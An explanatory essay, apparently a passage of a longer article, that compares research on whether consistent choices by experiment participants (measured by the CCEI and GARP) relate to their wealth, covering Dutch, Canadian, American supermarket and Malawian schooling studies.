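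Intelligence could also explain why consistent people have more wealth. Some participants had taken a three-question test that includes this puzzle: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? (Many people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.) Each additional correct answer was associated with about 12% more wealth. Controlling for scores on this test somewhat reduced the estimated link between consistency and wealth but did not eliminate it. The test and consistency scores had a correlation of only 0.19, so they don't measure the same thing. But only 467 of the 1,182 participants had taken both tests, and Choi and colleagues gave the others the average score on the three questions. With so much missing data, the adjustment can't rule out intelligence as an explanation.

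The extra wealth seems to have been partly in housing. People with a CCEI one standard deviation higher were 4.7 percentage points more likely to own a home, and they held a larger share of their wealth in housing. Dutch tax law strongly favours homes bought with a mortgage, so Choi and colleagues suggest that buying one was often a good financial decision. High scorers also tended to keep less of their wealth in current and savings accounts, though this evidence is weaker. They were not clearly more likely to own shares.

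### Consistent ways to waste money

Someone can get a perfect CCEI and still make bad choices. Choi and colleagues give the example of a participant who always puts every point in the same account. If she always chooses blue, then on a line that runs from 50 blue points to 100 red points, she takes an even chance of 50 points or nothing when she could have had an even chance of 100 or nothing. Nobody who wants points should do this, whatever her attitude to risk. Yet her choices maximise a utility function, the number of blue points, so her score is 1.

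Only 29 participants almost always behaved like this, but many others sometimes put more points in the more expensive account. To detect such choices, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of every choice, with the two colours swapped, and calculated the score again. Both accounts were equally likely to pay, so a participant who cared only about points should not mind the swap. Somebody who always chooses blue contradicts her mirrored choices, which are always red. On this stricter test, the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

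After adjusting for the ordinary score, Choi and colleagues found no evidence that the stricter score helped predict wealth, even though it also penalises wasting money. They think the stricter score may just be a noisier measure of the same ability.

The CCEI can also give a low score to a perfectly consistent agent, such as the money-hating one with U(w) = −w. Participants had to choose a combination on the line, so this agent couldn't refuse the points. On the line from 50 blue points to 100 red points, it would choose 50 blue, because this gives it the lowest expected payment. On a line from 100 blue to 50 red, it would choose 50 red. In each case, the other choice would have used only half its budget, so its CCEI would be no higher than 0.5.

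This happens because GARP is based on the assumption that people want more of what they are buying. A high score in this experiment is therefore evidence that someone consistently wants more money, which is a narrower quality than consistency. A link between that quality and wealth would be less surprising. Still, few Dutch adults want to be poor, and most low scores probably come from carelessness or confusion.

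Satisfying GARP doesn't require much intelligence either. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that worms choosing between two kinds of bacteria did not violate it. The worms faced seven budget lines instead of 25, and the researchers averaged their choices over many trials, so this was a much easier test than the Dutch one.

### Canadian subjects

In the working paper *Inconsistency Pays?*, Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2010) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They analysed 72 choices made by each of 881 people in Canada in 2002 and 2003, 40 about waiting for money and 32 about risk.

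In the questions about waiting, participants chose between $65 and a larger sum paid a month or a year later. The $65 would be paid today, tomorrow, in a month or in a year. The larger sum offered an annual return of 5%, 20%, 50%, 100% or 200%.

Berg and colleagues called a participant time-consistent if her answers didn't depend on when the wait started. For example, if she required a minimum return of 50% to wait a year starting today, she had to require the same minimum to wait a year starting next month. Only 123 of the 881 participants passed this demanding test.

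They then worked out what each participant's answers were worth, using present value at a 5% interest rate for the choices about waiting and expected value for the risky choices. The total is therefore a calculated payoff from all 72 choices, not the cash anyone took home.

By this measure, time-inconsistent participants earned $213 more on average than time-consistent ones. Participants whom Berg and colleagues classified as violating expected utility theory earned $112 more than the rest. These differences are large, given that the highest and lowest totals in the sample were $1,159 apart.

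Part of the second difference came from risk-taking. The $112 shrank to about $57 when Berg and colleagues adjusted for each participant's risk-taking and time-inconsistency, and to $47 when they also adjusted for age, income, success in school and other characteristics. The difference between time-inconsistent and time-consistent participants stayed close to $200 throughout.

### The best and worst answers are both consistent

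Most of the $213 came from the questions with a one-year wait, which paid the most for waiting. The table shows the value of three ways of answering those twenty questions.

| Answers to the one-year questions | Time-consistent? | Present value |
|---|---|---|
| Never waits | Yes | $1,283 |
| Waits only if the wait starts in a month or a year | No | $1,705 |
| Always waits | Yes | $2,139 |

The first and last figures are also the lowest and highest that Berg and colleagues report for any participant. Always waiting gives the best possible result and never waiting the worst.

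The same is true of the risky choices. A participant who always picks the option with the higher expected value gets the highest expected payoff, and her choices satisfy expected utility theory with a utility function that is linear in money. The participant with the highest expected payoff in the whole experiment would therefore be patient, neutral about risk and consistent on both tests.

Inconsistent participants did better on average because so many of the consistent ones were near the bottom. Berg and colleagues say that most of them were consistently impatient or consistently averse to risk. For example, the researchers compared answers about a one-month wait starting today with answers about the same wait starting in a year. Of the 302 people who gave the same answers in both cases, 36% never waited and 23% always did. Of the 579 who changed their answers, 42% always waited when the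 wait started in a year.

The comparison could be reversed in a more patient population. If most of the consistent participants had always waited, they would have earned more than the inconsistent ones, even with the same test and payoffs.

Berg and colleagues illustrate the problem with someone who spends her whole pay on a party every payday. She is time-consistent as long as she never stops. If she becomes more patient and starts to save, she fails the consistency test, but her bank balance grows. They argue that economists shouldn't treat consistency as a sign of good decisions without checking how it affects people. The experiment supports this, because somebody who always refuses a 200% return gets a perfect score for consistency despite showing poor financial judgement.

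Such a refusal may have causes other than taste. Suppose a participant can borrow at 20% a year and must choose between $65 today and $195 in a year. She could choose the $195, borrow $162.50 today, and repay the loan when the $195 arrives. Fisher's landowner would therefore take the larger sum however impatient she was. Somebody who consistently takes the $65 may be unable to borrow, may doubt that the later payment will arrive, or may not have thought of borrowing.

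### Did the second group really violate expected utility theory?

Berg and colleagues based much of their second classification on two questions. The first offered a choice between $60 for certain and an even chance of $120 or nothing. The second offered a choice between $60 for certain and an even chance of $80 or $40. Both gambles pay $60 on average.

More than half of the participants (462) accepted one gamble and refused the other. Most of them accepted the smaller gamble and refused the larger. Berg and colleagues counted people who switched in this way as violating expected utility theory, unless their other answers showed that they were risk-neutral.

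But switching doesn't violate the theory. Suppose a participant has the following utilities.

| Payment | $0 | $40 | $60 | $80 | $120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 50 | 60 | 75 | 100 |

The larger gamble has an expected utility of 50, so she prefers the certain $60. The smaller gamble has an expected utility of 62.5, so she prefers it. She always wants more money and maximises expected utility in both choices. Her utility curve is concave over some amounts and convex over others, like that of someone who buys both insurance and lottery tickets.

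Some participants did make choices that no expected-utility maximiser who wants more money could make. For example, 79 accepted a gamble but turned it down when the chance of winning went up, and 57 gave a similar kind of answer to a set of questions about unknown probabilities. Together, these groups include at most 136 people, while Berg and colleagues counted 553 violators.

The "violators" are therefore mostly people whose attitude to risk varied with the gamble. Most of those who didn't switch were cautious, since 359 refused both gambles and only 60 accepted both. With so many cautious people, that group's lower expected payoffs aren't surprising.

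Berg and colleagues were more puzzled that this group also did worse on the questions about waiting, by $93. Distrust might explain this. A participant who isn't sure the experimenters will pay her in a year has good reason to take the money now, and may prefer certain payments to gambles for the same reason.

The paper also reports a third kind of inconsistency. Berg and colleagues invited 156 participants back after six months to answer the same 72 questions. They report that these people changed between 31 and 72 of their answers, with a median of 57.5, and that people near the median did best. These numbers are hard to believe, because somebody who tossed a coin for every answer both times would change only about 36. A median of 57.5 would mean that most people systematically reversed their earlier choices. The numbers would make more sense as counts of unchanged answers, and in that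 case payoffs rose with consistency over much of the range.

### Why the two studies disagree

The Dutch and Canadian results could both be true of the same people, because someone who counts as consistent in one study can count as inconsistent in the other. GARP requires only that some ranking fits the choices, not that people maximise expected utility. A Dutch participant whose attitude to risk changed with the size of the gamble could still have a perfect score. Choi and colleagues didn't ask about waiting, so a participant's patience could change from month to month without affecting her CCEI.

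Choi and colleagues compared choices in an experiment with wealth that households had built up elsewhere over many years, whereas Berg and colleagues calculated each participant's consistency and payoff from the same twenty answers. A participant who never waited was therefore bound to be both time-consistent and badly paid.

Risk-taking illustrates why choices with higher expected payoffs in an experiment needn't make people richer outside it. In the Canadian experiment, participants who took more risk had higher expected payoffs, which is unsurprising when the riskier option often pays more on average. In the Dutch experiment, participants who took more risk came from slightly poorer households, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

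In the Canadian experiment, participants from high-income households earned about $90 more than otherwise similar participants from low-income households. Patience may have raised their incomes, but it is also easier to wait a year for $195 if you don't need the $65 for immediate expenses.

The Dutch study is better evidence on whether consistent people end up richer, because it measured what people owned. The Canadian study better shows that people can be consistent without making good use of their opportunities.

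### What inconsistent shopping costs

Neither experiment shows how much money people lose through inconsistent choices in everyday life. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) examines two years of supermarket records, from 1991 to 1993, covering food purchases by 494 households in an American city. Of these households, 396 violated GARP at least once.

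To judge how serious the violations were, they calculated how much a trader could make from each one. In the fruit example, a trader could buy the week 2 basket at week 1 prices for $19, and the week 1 basket at week 2 prices for $16. The shopper paid $20 for each, so selling them to her at that price would make the trader $5, or 12.5% of the $40 she spent. Her CCEI of 0.95 makes the same mistake look smaller because it depends only on the easiest way to remove the contradiction, which is to ignore the $1 she could have saved in week 1. The trader's profit also includes the $4 she could have saved in week 2.

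For the American households, the typical figure was about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 a month out of $213. This measures how badly their purchases fit a single ranking. Nobody took the money from them. Echenique and colleagues call the trader "a fictional character", and the households ate the food they paid for. So we can't add up the 6% over thirty years and conclude that they lost thousands of dollars.

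The true figure may also be smaller. The recorded shelf prices sometimes differed from what customers paid, and Echenique and colleagues could not rule out that such errors explained all the violations, though their test is lenient and tends to miss real inconsistency. A household may also have bought more pears in the second week because a guest liked them.

Poorer, older and less educated households had more serious violations. This resembles the pattern in the Dutch experiment, although the method, country and choices were all different. The similarity makes it less likely that the blue and red accounts produced the Dutch pattern, but it doesn't show whether inconsistency made anyone poorer.

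### Cause and effect

Choi and colleagues interpret their result as a sign of decision-making ability. On this view, the care and skill that produce a high score also help people with mortgages, savings and many smaller choices. Wealth might instead make people more consistent, for example by giving them more practice with investments, or something else could improve both. The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, because the participants had accumulated most of their wealth before they took the test.

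Schooling could make people both more consistent and better off. In *The role of education interventions in improving economic rationality*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2018) studied its effect on consistency with a randomised trial in Malawi, where secondary schools charge fees. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in such trials, summarises the study in *The Impact of Secondary Education on Economic Decision-Making in Malawi*. In 2012, the researchers paid a year's fees and a small cash allowance, worth about $70 in all, for girls in randomly selected classrooms. Four years later, they asked the participants to divide money between options with different risks and between different dates.

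Girls who had received the support in ninth grade made choices that were 3.3 percentage points more rational than the comparison group's when the task involved risk, and 3.1 points more rational when it involved time. The support had no effect on girls in tenth grade.

Girls in both ninth and tenth grade got the money, but the programme mainly improved the education of the ninth-graders. They were 8.3 percentage points less likely to drop out, and 14.1 points more likely to pass the national exam at the end of tenth grade. If the cash alone had improved their decisions, the tenth-graders should have benefited as well. According to J-PAL, changes in preferences, cognitive ability and personality explain only about a third of the improvement.

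The trial is good evidence that schooling can make people's choices more consistent. Schooling can also raise earnings independently of consistency, for example by qualifying someone for a better job, so some of the link between consistency and wealth could come from education. In the Dutch data, however, the level of education explained little of the link, since removing it from the analysis raised the estimated link by only about 7%. The quality of a person's schooling might explain more, but Choi and colleagues had no measure of it.

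There is less evidence on whether being poor makes people inconsistent. *Economic Status and Decision-Making Behavior* reports that lower-income participants in a large online experiment were more susceptible to decoys, which are extra options that change a person's choice between two others. A smaller experiment in the same paper found no significant relationship. Both experiments compared people who already had different incomes, so, like the Dutch study, they can't establish causation.

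Hunger is easier to study in an experiment than poverty, because researchers can ask people to skip a meal. *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger* describes an experiment that used much the same task as the Dutch one and found that hunger had no significant effect on how consistently people chose. This counts a little against the idea that any pressing need makes choices inconsistent, though skipping a meal is very different from worrying about the rent for years.

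None of these studies changed how consistent people were and then measured their wealth. Researchers could go back to Malawi in twenty years and find out whether the women who received support own more than the others. Even if those women do own more, it would be hard to say how much of the difference came from better decisions, because the programme also helped them pass their exams.
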